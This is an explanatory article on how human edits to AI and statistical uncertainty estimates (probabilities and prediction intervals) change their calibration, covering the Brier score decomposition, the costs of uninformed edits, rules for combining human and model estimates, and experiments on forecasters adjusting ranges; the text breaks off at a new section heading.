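# When human edits to an AI's uncertainty estimates make them less calibrated

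## What an uncertainty estimate is and how its calibration is measured

An uncertainty estimate is a probability, a range or a full distribution that expresses how sure a model or a person is about something not yet known. Weather models, medical risk calculators, sales forecasting software and many AI classifiers produce such estimates alongside their predictions. In many workplaces a person can change an estimate before anyone acts on it, and any such change is an edit. An estimate is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An edit can make an estimate better or worse calibrated.

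Suppose a company orders stock once a month, and its forecasting model predicts with 90% probability that next month's demand for a product will be between 800 and 1,200 units. A planner thinks this range is too wide to be useful and narrows it to 900 to 1,100, but leaves the "90%" label unchanged. The purchasing team then orders 1,100 units. If the model's range was calibrated and demand follows a bell curve around 1,000, the narrowed range will contain demand only about 59% of the time. The company will run short about one month in five, compared with one month in twenty if it ordered 1,200. But the planner may know something the model lacks, such as a signed contract that fixes most of the demand, in which case the narrower range could be right. One month's sales are not enough to tell whether the edit was justified.

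### Probabilities, ranges and distributions

A probability estimate is a single number for an event that either happens or does not, such as a 30% chance that a product sells out. A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome, and a user can calculate probabilities and intervals from it. Statisticians usually write it as a function F(y), the probability that the outcome is y or less. Inverting F gives quantiles. For example, demand should stay below the 0.95 quantile 95% of the time. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile.

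Forecasting models represent their distributions in different ways. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers general-purpose forecasters, which are pretrained on large collections of data so that they can predict series they were not trained on. Some output the parameters of a curve, some a probability for each of many bins, some a fixed set of quantiles, and some only a batch of simulated futures, from which the user has to estimate probabilities by counting outcomes. The form of the output limits what a planner can use. The model in *t0* (2026) outputs quantiles at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so the widest central range it supplies directly is 80%. A planner who wants a 90% range has to choose a rule for extending it.

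### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is measured over a collection of forecasts. Probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the condition (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). Intervals are checked by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A set of 90% intervals is too narrow if it contains 60% of outcomes and too wide if it contains 99%.

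Pooling the whole collection can hide miscalibration. If 90% intervals contain 99% of outcomes one week ahead and 81% eight weeks ahead, their average coverage is 90%, and they look perfectly calibrated. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five of the general-purpose forecasters and found them better calibrated than the baseline models, with no systematic lean toward over- or underconfidence. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, which also checks each forecast step separately, reports distinct and systematic miscalibration that standard metrics often obscure. The effects of edits can cancel out in the same way. A planner who narrows the ranges for half the products and widens the rest may leave overall coverage at 90% while making every range too narrow or too wide.

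Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) used a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* to show a deeper limit of coverage. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each depending partly on a "current state" that a forecaster might observe, and scored four hypothetical forecasters. The ideal forecaster made full use of the current state. The climatological forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The unfocused forecaster observed the state but used it imprecisely. Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised it, assigned each forecast at random to one of three biased students.

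| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

All four pass the coverage check, yet the climatological intervals are about 40% wider than the ideal ones. A forecast's sharpness is how narrow it is, and Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated. The calibration requirement is essential because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a planner can increase it just by entering narrower intervals.

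Merely typing in different probabilities cannot raise their resolution, which is how well they separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) treats resolution as the information content of forecasts and argues that an evaluation based only on coverage is incomplete because coverage checks miss resolution entirely.

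### The Brier score and its three parts

For yes-or-no events, the Brier score combines calibration and resolution in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters worsen their expected score if they report anything other than their best estimate, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

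The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability. In group k, let p be the stated probability, q the share of cases in which the event happened, and w the group's share of all cases. The average score within the group works out as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Write ȳ for the overall frequency of the event. Averaging q(1 − q) over the groups gives ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the spread of the q's around ȳ, and so:

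Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is called reliability, but it measures calibration error, so zero means perfect calibration. The second is resolution, which improves the score by lowering it. The third is the variance of the outcomes, often labelled "uncertainty", which no forecaster can change. It equals the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, so a set of forecasts beats that baseline only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

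Here are ten invented forecasts of whether a product will sell out, with edits by two planners.

| Product | Machine | Planner A | Planner B | Sold out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | No |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% | No |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 20% | No |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 20% | No |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 80% | Yes |
| 6 | 80% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| 7 | 80% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| 8 | 80% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
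| 9 | 80% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 80% | No |

| | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Planner A | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.170 |
| Planner B | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

The machine is perfectly calibrated on these ten: one in five of its 20% products sold out, and four in five of its 80% products. Planner A pushed every figure toward certainty. The groups stayed the same, so resolution did not move and the whole effect of the edit is a calibration error. Planner B changed one figure, for product 5, perhaps after a call from a big customer. B's calibration term is the worst of the three, and B's Brier score is much the best. A study that reported only the total score would miss the damage to calibration, and one that reported only calibration would miss that B's edit was worth making.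 (Ten cases are far too few to judge a real planner by.)

The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ranges and full distributions by adding it up over every possible threshold. In the simulation above, the ideal forecaster scored 0.56 and the climatological forecaster 0.78.

### Log-odds and the calibration slope

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing edits near certainty. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49:1 to 99:1. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, with matching negative values below 50%. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so it suits measuring how far an edit has moved a probability.

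Analysts use it to describe the shape of a calibration error. They fit a straight line:

log-odds of the actual frequency = slope × log-odds of the stated probability + intercept

Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Stated probabilities are over-extreme (closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify) if the slope is below 1, and under-extreme if it is above 1. Planner A's edits have a slope of 0.63, so they are over-extreme.

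*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with both overconfident and underconfident estimates. In it, 300 novices estimated the probability that a pictured white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. Before they saw any AI output, the novices were overconfident, with an average slope of about 0.28. At that slope, ignoring the small intercept, cells that a novice rates 90% likely to be blasts turn out to be blasts about 65% of the time. The image classifier was underconfident. It was right on about 94% of the images, but its developers had trained it to match human probability judgments, and its stated probabilities were too cautious for its accuracy. The researchers recalibrated it by correcting its probabilities with a formula fitted to its record. Its reliability term fell from 0.036 to 0.005,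 and more than 80% of its outputs were then either at most 10% or at least 90%.

The slope describes how spread out the probabilities are, not whether they are too high or too low overall. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) used data from 894 patients to recheck a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its slope was 0.93, close to ideal, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

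### Kinds of edit

People change uncertainty estimates in several ways, and each bears on calibration differently.

- Moving the centre: the planner shifts 800–1,200 to 900–1,300 and keeps the width.
- Changing the width: 800–1,200 becomes 900–1,100 or 700–1,300. Narrowing is the likelier mistake, since people's own ranges tend to come out too narrow, a habit known as overprecision. The label matters as much as the numbers. In the opening example, a planner who relabelled the narrowed range "59%" would have kept it calibrated.
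- Moving a probability: 30% becomes 45%.
- Rounding or rewording: 97% becomes 100%, or 30% becomes "possible". Rounding up to 100% looks trivial and is an infinite step in log-odds. Rewording leaves nothing to score, unless someone records what number readers take the word to mean.
- Overriding: the person replaces the machine's estimate or risk category with their own, for example "low risk" in place of "high risk".

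Writers use "shrinking" for two opposite edits. Shrinking an interval from 800–1,200 to 900–1,100 expresses more certainty, while shrinking a probability from 90% to 70% expresses less. Calling the first edit "narrowing" and the second "pulling toward 50%" avoids this confusion, though the second term can still mislead when events are rare. If 5% of patients have a complication, raising one patient's estimated risk from 8% to 20% moves it toward 50% but away from the typical risk.

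### Calibration, accuracy and good decisions

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can stay fixed while calibration changes a lot. The blood-cell classifier was right on about 94% of images both before and after its recalibration. Ranking measures don't measure calibration either. The usual one in medicine, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability in the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, though even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

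Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that at the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

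Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Hegeman and colleagues construct two perfectly calibrated systems with identical resolution. System A assigns 0% to a sixth of cases, 100% to another sixth and 50% to the rest. System B assigns about 21% to half the cases and 79% to the other half. System A is more valuable to a doctor who treats whenever the risk exceeds 25%, while System B is more valuable to one who treats above 50%. An edit could therefore leave calibration and resolution unchanged and still improve or worsen decisions, depending on the threshold for action.

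### What a study must record

To show that edits harmed calibration, a study needs the machine's estimate before the edit, the estimate after it, and the outcome for each case. Researchers can then score both sets of estimates against the same outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues follow the principle that forecasts should be judged only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, wherever the forecasts came from, so the same measure applies to the machine's estimates and the human-edited ones.

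All three must come from the same cases. Planners probably edit the forecasts for products that look hardest to predict, so comparing edited forecasts with unedited ones would confuse the effect of editing with the difficulty of the product. The machine's own score is needed because the machine may have been poorly calibrated to begin with. When researchers tested a model for obstructive coronary disease on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its calibration slope was 0.63 and it overestimated risk, so a doctor who lowered its high estimates might well have improved them. If software overwrites the machine's number with the human's, this comparison becomes permanently impossible.

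Sample size also matters. If 100 intervals have a true coverage of 90%, the observed coverage can easily be 84% or 96% by chance. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without.

The edited figure may influence the outcome used to judge it, so the outcome needs checking too. In the opening example, suppose customers wanted 1,180 units but the company had stocked only 1,100. Recorded sales will be 1,100, which falls inside the planner's narrowed range, and the edit will look like a success. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in medicine, where a prediction model can guide treatment in a way that helps bring about the predicted result, so that the model scores well while patients do worse.

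Studies that lack one of the three records give only indirect evidence. They can suggest why an edit might worsen calibration, but they cannot show that one did. Many measure how well calibrated people are on their own, or how good their final decisions are with an AI's help. The blood-cell experiment is also indirect evidence, because the novices gave their own probabilities and nobody edited the classifier's.

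## What probability theory says about editing a calibrated estimate

If a person edits a calibrated estimate without adding information that the machine lacked, the edit worsens the expected Brier score by an amount that can be calculated exactly. If they do add such information, the edit can help, provided that its size matches how much that information should change the estimate.

### The cost of an edit that adds no information

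Write p for the machine's probability, q for the edited one and Y for the outcome, coded 1 or 0 as before. (In the previous section q stood for an observed frequency.) Suppose that among all cases with a given p and a given q, the event happens with frequency p:

E[Y | p, q] = p

Here E means the long-run average, and the bar means "among cases with". The condition requires that the machine is calibrated and that q adds no information about the outcome once p is known. Edits made on a whim, to reach a round number, or to please a manager usually meet this condition.

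Now split the error of the edited estimate into two steps, q − Y = (q − p) + (p − Y). Squaring and averaging gives:

E[(q − Y)²] = E[(q − p)²] + 2E[(q − p)(p − Y)] + E[(p − Y)²]

The middle term is zero, because p − Y averages zero among cases that share the same p and q. The last term is the machine's own Brier score. The edits therefore raise the expected score by E[(q − p)²], their average squared size. In the previous section's example, Planner A moved all ten probabilities by 10 percentage points, which made A's score 0.010, or 0.1², worse than the machine's. A 20-point edit raises the expected score four times as much as a 10-point edit. Moving a calibrated probability toward 50% raises it as much as moving the probability the same distance toward certainty.

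*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that the result holds for other strictly proper scores, with a different measure of distance. For full distributions under the continuous ranked probability score, the expected score worsens by the squared gap between the cumulative curves before and after the edit, added up over all values. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is much harsher near certainty. Rounding a calibrated 97% up to 100% adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score but makes the expected logarithmic score infinite.

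The damage does not always appear as miscalibration. Suppose an editor takes equal numbers of 70% and 90% cases and writes "80%" on all of them. The event happens in 80% of the merged group, so the edited figures are perfectly calibrated. Every figure has still moved by 10 points, and the Brier score rises by 0.01. The whole increase is lost resolution, because nobody can now tell the safer cases from the riskier ones. In general the cost has two parts:

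E[(q − p)²] = E[(q − E[p | q])²] + E[Var(p | q)]

The first part is calibration error and the second is lost resolution.

Calibration alone does not guarantee the starting condition. A model that gives every patient the overall rate of a disease is calibrated, and a doctor who glances at the charts can easily improve on it. To cover such cases, write m for the frequency of the event among cases with a given p and q, whatever it turns out to be. The same algebra then gives:

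Change in Brier score = E[(q − m)²] − E[(p − m)²]

An edit helps if it brings the estimate closer to m, the right probability given everything known. If the machine gives 30% and m is 45%, any edit to between 30% and 60% improves the expected score. An edit to above 60% moves the estimate more than twice as far as the evidence justifies, so leaving it alone would have been better.

### Narrowing and moving an interval

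The simplest case for intervals is a model whose errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A calibrated 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre. In the running example of 800 to 1,200 units, one standard deviation is about 122 units. The table shows how coverage changes if the planner edits the interval without new information and keeps the "90%" label.

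| Edit | Resulting interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800–1,200 | 90% |
| Narrow by 30% | 860–1,140 | 75% |
| Move the centre up by half a standard deviation | 861–1,261 | 86% |
| Both | 921–1,201 | 69% |

Narrowing the range does more harm here than moving its centre, and doing both does more harm than either alone. In the last row, demand falls below the edited range in about 26% of months and above it in only 5%. A purchasing team that orders the upper limit would order almost exactly what it did before and run short no more often, so it might never notice the problem. A finance team that used the lower limit to forecast minimum revenue would be wrong about one month in four.

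### What private information justifies

Private information means relevant facts that the person has and the model lacks. Suppose the planner has talked to several large customers, and what they said explains 36% of the variance in the model's errors. The remaining variance is 64% of the original, so the standard deviation is 80% of the original and the correct interval is 20% narrower. The centre also shifts, so if the customers' plans imply 73 extra units, the planner should replace 800–1,200 with roughly 913–1,233.

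Keeping coverage at 90% requires both moving the centre and narrowing the interval. A planner who moves the centre correctly but keeps the old width gets about 96% coverage, which is safe, but the interval is wider than necessary. A planner who narrows the interval by 20% without moving the centre gets only about 81% coverage.

The same arithmetic shows how much a planner must know to justify narrowing a range by a given amount. Making it 30% narrower requires information that explains 51% of the variance in the model's errors. Halving it, as in the opening example, requires information that explains 75%, which a signed contract might provide. Vaguer knowledge, such as hunches that have a correlation of 0.3 with the model's errors, would be useful in many businesses, but it explains only 9% of the variance and justifies a range less than 5% narrower.

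Knowledge justifies an edit only if it explains variance that the model has left unexplained. A planner may understand why demand rises every December, but if the model already accounts for the season, that knowledge doesn't justify an edit.

### Random edits

Edits can do harm even without a bias toward optimism or overconfidence. Suppose planners take the AI's calibrated 90% estimates and, at random, move half of them up by one unit of log-odds, to 96%, and half down by one unit, to 77%. The event still happens 90% of the time in both groups, so the first figure is too high and the second too low. The expected Brier score rises from 0.090 to about 0.101.

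The psychologist Frank Yates split the Brier score into parts that show how noise makes it worse. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) sets out the score as the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice the covariance between the two, plus the squared difference between their averages. Noise that averages zero in percentage points and is unrelated to the machine's estimate or the outcome changes only the variance of the forecasts, so the score worsens by exactly the variance of the noise.

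Random edits can also make editors look overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model's log-odds follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and editors add random steps with a standard deviation of 1. Among the cases that end up at 88%, the event happens only about 80% of the time, because many of these estimates were lower before a random edit raised them. The calibration slope falls from 1 to about 0.7. An analyst would conclude that the editors exaggerate, although none of them favors edits toward certainty.

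Editing interval widths has a similar effect. If planners narrow half of their 90% ranges by 30% and widen the other half by 30%, average coverage falls to about 86%, because narrowing lowers coverage by 15 points while widening raises it by only 7.

Noise also reduces the value of real knowledge. If the planner whose information explains 36% of the variance also shifts the centre at random, with a standard deviation of 61 units, the remaining error is about 94% of the model's instead of 80%. The planner has still improved the forecast, but a range 20% narrower than the model's now covers only 84% of outcomes.

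### No combining rule is always safe

Often the person editing the machine's estimate also has their own, and the edit in effect combines the two. If both estimates are calibrated, it seems that combining them by a sensible rule, such as averaging, should at least not make calibration worse.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more sources into a yes-or-no answer. They call a rule reliable if its share of correct answers is never lower than that of the least accurate source, in any possible setting. They prove that every reliable rule follows the same source every time, except possibly when another source gives exactly 0% or 100%.

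The proof builds a setting in which a given rule fails. The invented example below does the same for averaging, with 100 patients.

| Patients | True state | Model | Doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 27 | Ill | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 27 | Ill | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
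| 36 | Healthy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model is perfectly calibrated: 27 of the 30 patients it puts at 90% are ill, as are two of the five it puts at 40%. The doctor is perfectly calibrated too. With a cut-off of 50%, each classifies 95 patients correctly. The average of their estimates classifies only 94 correctly, because it puts the six healthy patients they disagree on at 65%, making all six false alarms. The average is also badly calibrated, since none of the patients at 65% is ill, while all of those at 70% and 95% are.

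In the same example, a clinic that follows the model except where the doctor is completely certain gets 97 right. Near-certainty is not enough to justify overriding the model, because calibrated 95% estimates are right 95% of the time across all cases but may be right far less often in the cases where the other source disagrees.

The theorem is about accuracy, and Peng and colleagues point out that under squared error a simple average is never worse than the worst source. In the example, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.039 to 0.030 even as accuracy falls and calibration breaks down. The theorem is also about guarantees across every setting, so it does not show that averaging usually fails. Independent sources, or data on how their estimates relate to each other and to the outcomes, allow a combination to do better reliably, but a person editing one forecast at a time rarely has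 either.

### Overlapping evidence

Independence matters because people can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model reads a scan and gives a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. A doctor who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, reads the same scan and says the patient is ill. If the doctor's evidence were independent, the odds should rise fourfold to 36 to 1, or about 97%. But if the model has already extracted everything the scan contains, and the doctor looked at nothing else, the probability should stay at 90%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called signal dependence neglect, and it makes the edited estimate too extreme.

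In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) assume that the model and the person are each calibrated with respect to some way of grouping cases, which may be coarse or fine. The person supplies only a label, such as "ill", and a formula combines it with the model's probabilities. The researchers show that the best possible combination stays calibrated within the model's groups but generally not within the person's, because the label does not show how sure the person is. A doctor who is 95% sure and one who is 60% sure may both answer "ill". In the simulations, the average calibration error was zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the model's and the person's evidence overlapped and 0.14 when it did not.

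They then study a popular method that multiplies the model's probabilities by figures from the person's past record of right and wrong answers. The method assumes that the two sources err independently once the true answer is known. This assumption becomes less plausible as the model gets better at using evidence that the person also sees. If the model already makes perfect use of the shared evidence, adding an informative human label makes the result miscalibrated.

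The researchers tested this by combining nearly 29,000 human classifications of everyday images with the outputs of versions of one image classifier that differed only in calibration. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. A second test, on skin lesions, used simulated people. When the simulated person was given only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, and the classifier was given only the image, the best-calibrated classifier did produce the best combination. Both tests combined labels by formula, so they do not show how a person would edit a probability directly.

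Delegating each case to either the person or the model avoids double-counting. Each prediction comes from one source, so mixing cannot harm either source's calibration. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the system assigning the cases must then be calibrated finely enough to identify those in which the person is more likely to be right. If the person relies on facts that the system cannot observe, the system will generally assign some cases to the wrong source.

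How much overlap is too much depends on how good the starting estimate is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who has an estimate, sees an AI's, and does not know exactly how accurate the AI is. They ask when the person can use the AI's estimate and be sure of reducing the expected squared error. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, a small adjustment is always safe. With positively correlated errors, a safe adjustment exists only if:

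γ < δ(1 − R²)

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the added signal and the truth, γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two sources' errors, and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the starting estimate explains. The condition doesn't depend on which source is human, so it also applies to a person adjusting a machine's estimate. For example, if a planner edits a machine's estimate that explains 80% of the variation in demand, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. This limit becomes stricter as the machine's estimate improves. By contrast, someone who knows exactly how the two sources relate can benefit from any information that is not completely redundant.

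Byun and Wilder also measured these correlations for language models. On 181 forecasting questions from ForecastBench, which covers prediction markets and data series, the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human experts. When the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They tried to lower the correlations by changing the prompts, for example by asking the model to oppose the typical forecaster, but only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation.

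The 0.96 correlation may be misleading. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. An error that large may reflect a problem with how the forecasts were matched to outcomes, and if the same problem affected both sets of forecasts, it would raise the correlation. On yes-or-no questions, two cautious forecasters will also have similar errors even if they use different evidence, because both miss the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, in the same direction. The survey experiments, which have numerical results, are probably a better guide.

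An organisation could estimate the overlap from past cases and use it to set the weights, but the weights may not transfer to new subjects. Byun and Wilder fitted weights on some topics and applied them to another. For experiments on immigration attitudes, the squared error was about six times as high as with weights fitted on that topic. For several other topics, the error increased little or not at all.

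### Calibrating the model to the person's own confidence

Another approach is to change the number that the person sees. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) starts from the result that even a perfectly calibrated model can make good decisions impossible for a sensible user. A sensible user here is one who never becomes less willing to act when their own confidence or the model's goes up. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. The four groups are equally large, and each cell gives the share of patients who are ill.

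| | Doctor's estimate 40% | Doctor's estimate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Model's estimate 60% | 70% | 50% |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated, because the average chance of disease in each row and column matches the corresponding estimate. But when the doctor's estimate is 60%, a higher estimate from the model means a lower chance of disease. If treatment is worthwhile above 60%, the best policy is to treat only the patients on whom the two disagree, which no sensible doctor would do. If both estimates were 60% and the doctor took this as confirmation and edited the figure up to 70%, the edit would move it further from the true chance of 50%.

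The proposed remedy is to calibrate the model separately within each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The doctor would enter an estimate first, and the software would then display 10%, 70%, 70% or 50%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a sensible user can then make optimal decisions. The base result also implies that any further edit based on the doctor's stated confidence alone would worsen the Brier score, because the displayed figure already accounts for that confidence. Only a fact that the doctor's initial estimate did not reflect could justify a change.

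The experimental gains from this remedy have been small so far. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly picked card was red or black, saw an AI's probability and could then revise their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for the main groups, but the researchers biased which cards players saw, so that players' confidence matched the AI's well in some groups and badly in one. Players who started with the wrong colour switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-matched groups than in the badly matched one. Recalibrating the AI to the confidence of players in the badly matched group raised the rate of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. Players revised their own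 guesses, not the AI's probability, so this is indirect evidence about edits.

Matching may also help people learn when to trust a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how fast the harm from mistakes can shrink with experience. Without matching, a user with five levels of confidence and a model with 100 possible outputs may have to learn the right decision for each of 500 combinations. With perfect matching, the user needs to learn only five cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. The analysis assumes that the user finds out the true answer every time, which many doctors and planners never do.

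### When an edit should help

The formula for the change in Brier score shows that an edit improves the score only if it moves the estimate closer, on average, to the true frequency given everything known. A person can do this in several ways.

The case for editing an estimate is clearest when the planner knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. If a customer who buys 300 units a month has just gone bankrupt, the planner should lower the forecast, and doesn't need to work out how much weight to give the model. This resembles the exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem, where one source is followed only when it is certain.

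Weaker private information can also help, if it does not overlap much with the model's evidence and the person gives it roughly the right weight. An adjustment that is too small still captures part of the benefit, but one that is more than twice the right size is worse than none. Small edits are therefore safer when someone is unsure how useful their information is. Experiments with clinicians, covered later, measure how people weight their information in practice.

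Changed circumstances can justify an edit even if the person cannot predict the outcome any better than before. Calibration describes a model's record on past cases, which may not continue. Suppose a new competitor enters the market and the variance of the model's errors doubles. Its 90% intervals will now contain only about 76% of outcomes. A planner who realises that sales have become harder to predict, but has no idea whether they will rise or fall, should keep the centre of the range and widen it by about 41%.

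Finally, the model may have been miscalibrated from the start. With a calibration slope of 0.63, like that of the coronary disease model described earlier, a stated 90% corresponds to a true frequency of about 80%, setting aside any overall bias. A doctor who lowers the figure to 80% improves it without knowing anything more about the patient. A formula fitted to the model's record could make the same correction more consistently, but the doctor would then have to stop making it. Otherwise, the doctor's usual discount would lower a correct 80% to about 70%.

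## Experiments in which forecasters set or adjust ranges and probabilities

In experiments that give people a statistical range and let them adjust it, they change most of the ranges they see. They narrow ranges more often than they widen them, but usually stay fairly close to the original width. People who set a range from scratch do much worse, and the ranges they say they are 90% sure of contain the answer only about half the time.

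### Editing a supplied 95% range

In the most direct test, Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008, *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*) showed business students at Bilkent University in Turkey 18 share-price charts, each covering 25 weeks. The students thought the prices were real, but a computer had generated them by adding random noise to a flat, rising or falling line. Each chart came with a forecast for week 26 and a 95% prediction interval, both from Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method that projects a series' recent level and trend. Students could click on the chart to move the forecast or either end of the range, or leave everything unchanged. Most edits could add little, because the smoothing method suited these simple series well and the students had no company names, news or other private information.

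In the first study, the researchers told half of the 86 students that the figures came straight from forecasting software and the other half that an expert had already adjusted them. The software group changed 84% of the ranges, and the other group changed 79%. When students changed a range, they made it wider or narrower by an average of 24% in the software group and 22% in the other.

In the second study, with 128 students, a share-price specialist actually adjusted the forecasts. Some groups also saw the original forecast, the specialist's reasons, or both.

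| What students saw | Ranges changed | Average change in width, if changed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted forecast only | 88% | 27% | 86% |
| Adjusted and original forecasts | 85% | 17% | 93% |
| Adjusted forecast and reasons | 69% | 22% | 90% |
| Adjusted and original forecasts, and reasons | 65% | 17% | 95% |

Across the four groups, students narrowed 44% of the ranges, widened 32% and left 24% unchanged. Students who saw no reasons narrowed 52%, compared with 36% for those who saw reasons. Önkal and colleagues suggest that a lack of information gave students unwarranted confidence. However, the reasons seem to have reduced narrowing mainly because students who saw them left more ranges unchanged. Of the ranges they changed, students narrowed 60% without reasons and still narrowed 54% with them.

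Önkal and colleagues counted a hit when the range contained the expected value for week 26 (the point on the underlying line, without that week's random noise), so the hit rates do not measure coverage of actual prices. A good 95% range for a noisy price should contain its expected value almost every time, so a hit rate of 94% could go with much lower coverage. The hit rates also do not prove that editing made the ranges worse. Everyone in the first study saw the same 18 ranges, and if one of those had missed, the hit rate before editing would have been 94%, about what the students achieved. The differences between groups in the second study are more informative, because all four groups started from the same adjusted ranges. Students who saw only those ranges ended up with the fewest hits.

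If the supplied ranges were calibrated, and students narrowed and widened them by the same average amount, about 21%, then by a rough calculation coverage would fall from 95% to about 93%. The narrowed ranges alone would cover about 88%. Any needless shift in the centre would lower these figures further.

Other experiments mostly measured single-number forecasts, so they show what people do to the centre of a range but not to its width. In one by Lim and O'Connor (1995), which Önkal and colleagues describe, graduate students played a marketing manager who received a good statistical sales forecast each period. They earned money for accuracy, and the screen showed what they had earned and what they would have earned by leaving the forecasts alone. They kept editing the forecasts anyway and earned less than if they had left them unchanged. In a second version, the researchers made the forecast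 more accurate by averaging it with the actual outcome. Students edited it less often, but still made it worse.

Edits to single numbers do not always hurt. The review chapter *Judgmental Forecasting*, by Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock, cites work in which adjustments did no harm to near-optimal forecasts and generally improved poor ones. It also cites an experiment by Goodwin and Fildes (1999) that used series occasionally interrupted by special events, such as promotions. Participants tended to change the statistical forecast when it was reliable and to ignore it when it would have made a good starting point. A later review, *Forecasting* (2020), reports that explaining the forecast's rationale in that experiment improved adjustments only when the series had a simple pattern.

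Helping to choose the forecasting method also makes people edit its forecasts less. Önkal and colleagues describe an experiment in which users who had helped choose the method changed 16% of its forecasts, while those with little involvement changed 37%. Fewer edits help only if the forecasts are good, and people who chose a poor method might be just as attached to it.

### Forecasters who see a model's probabilities

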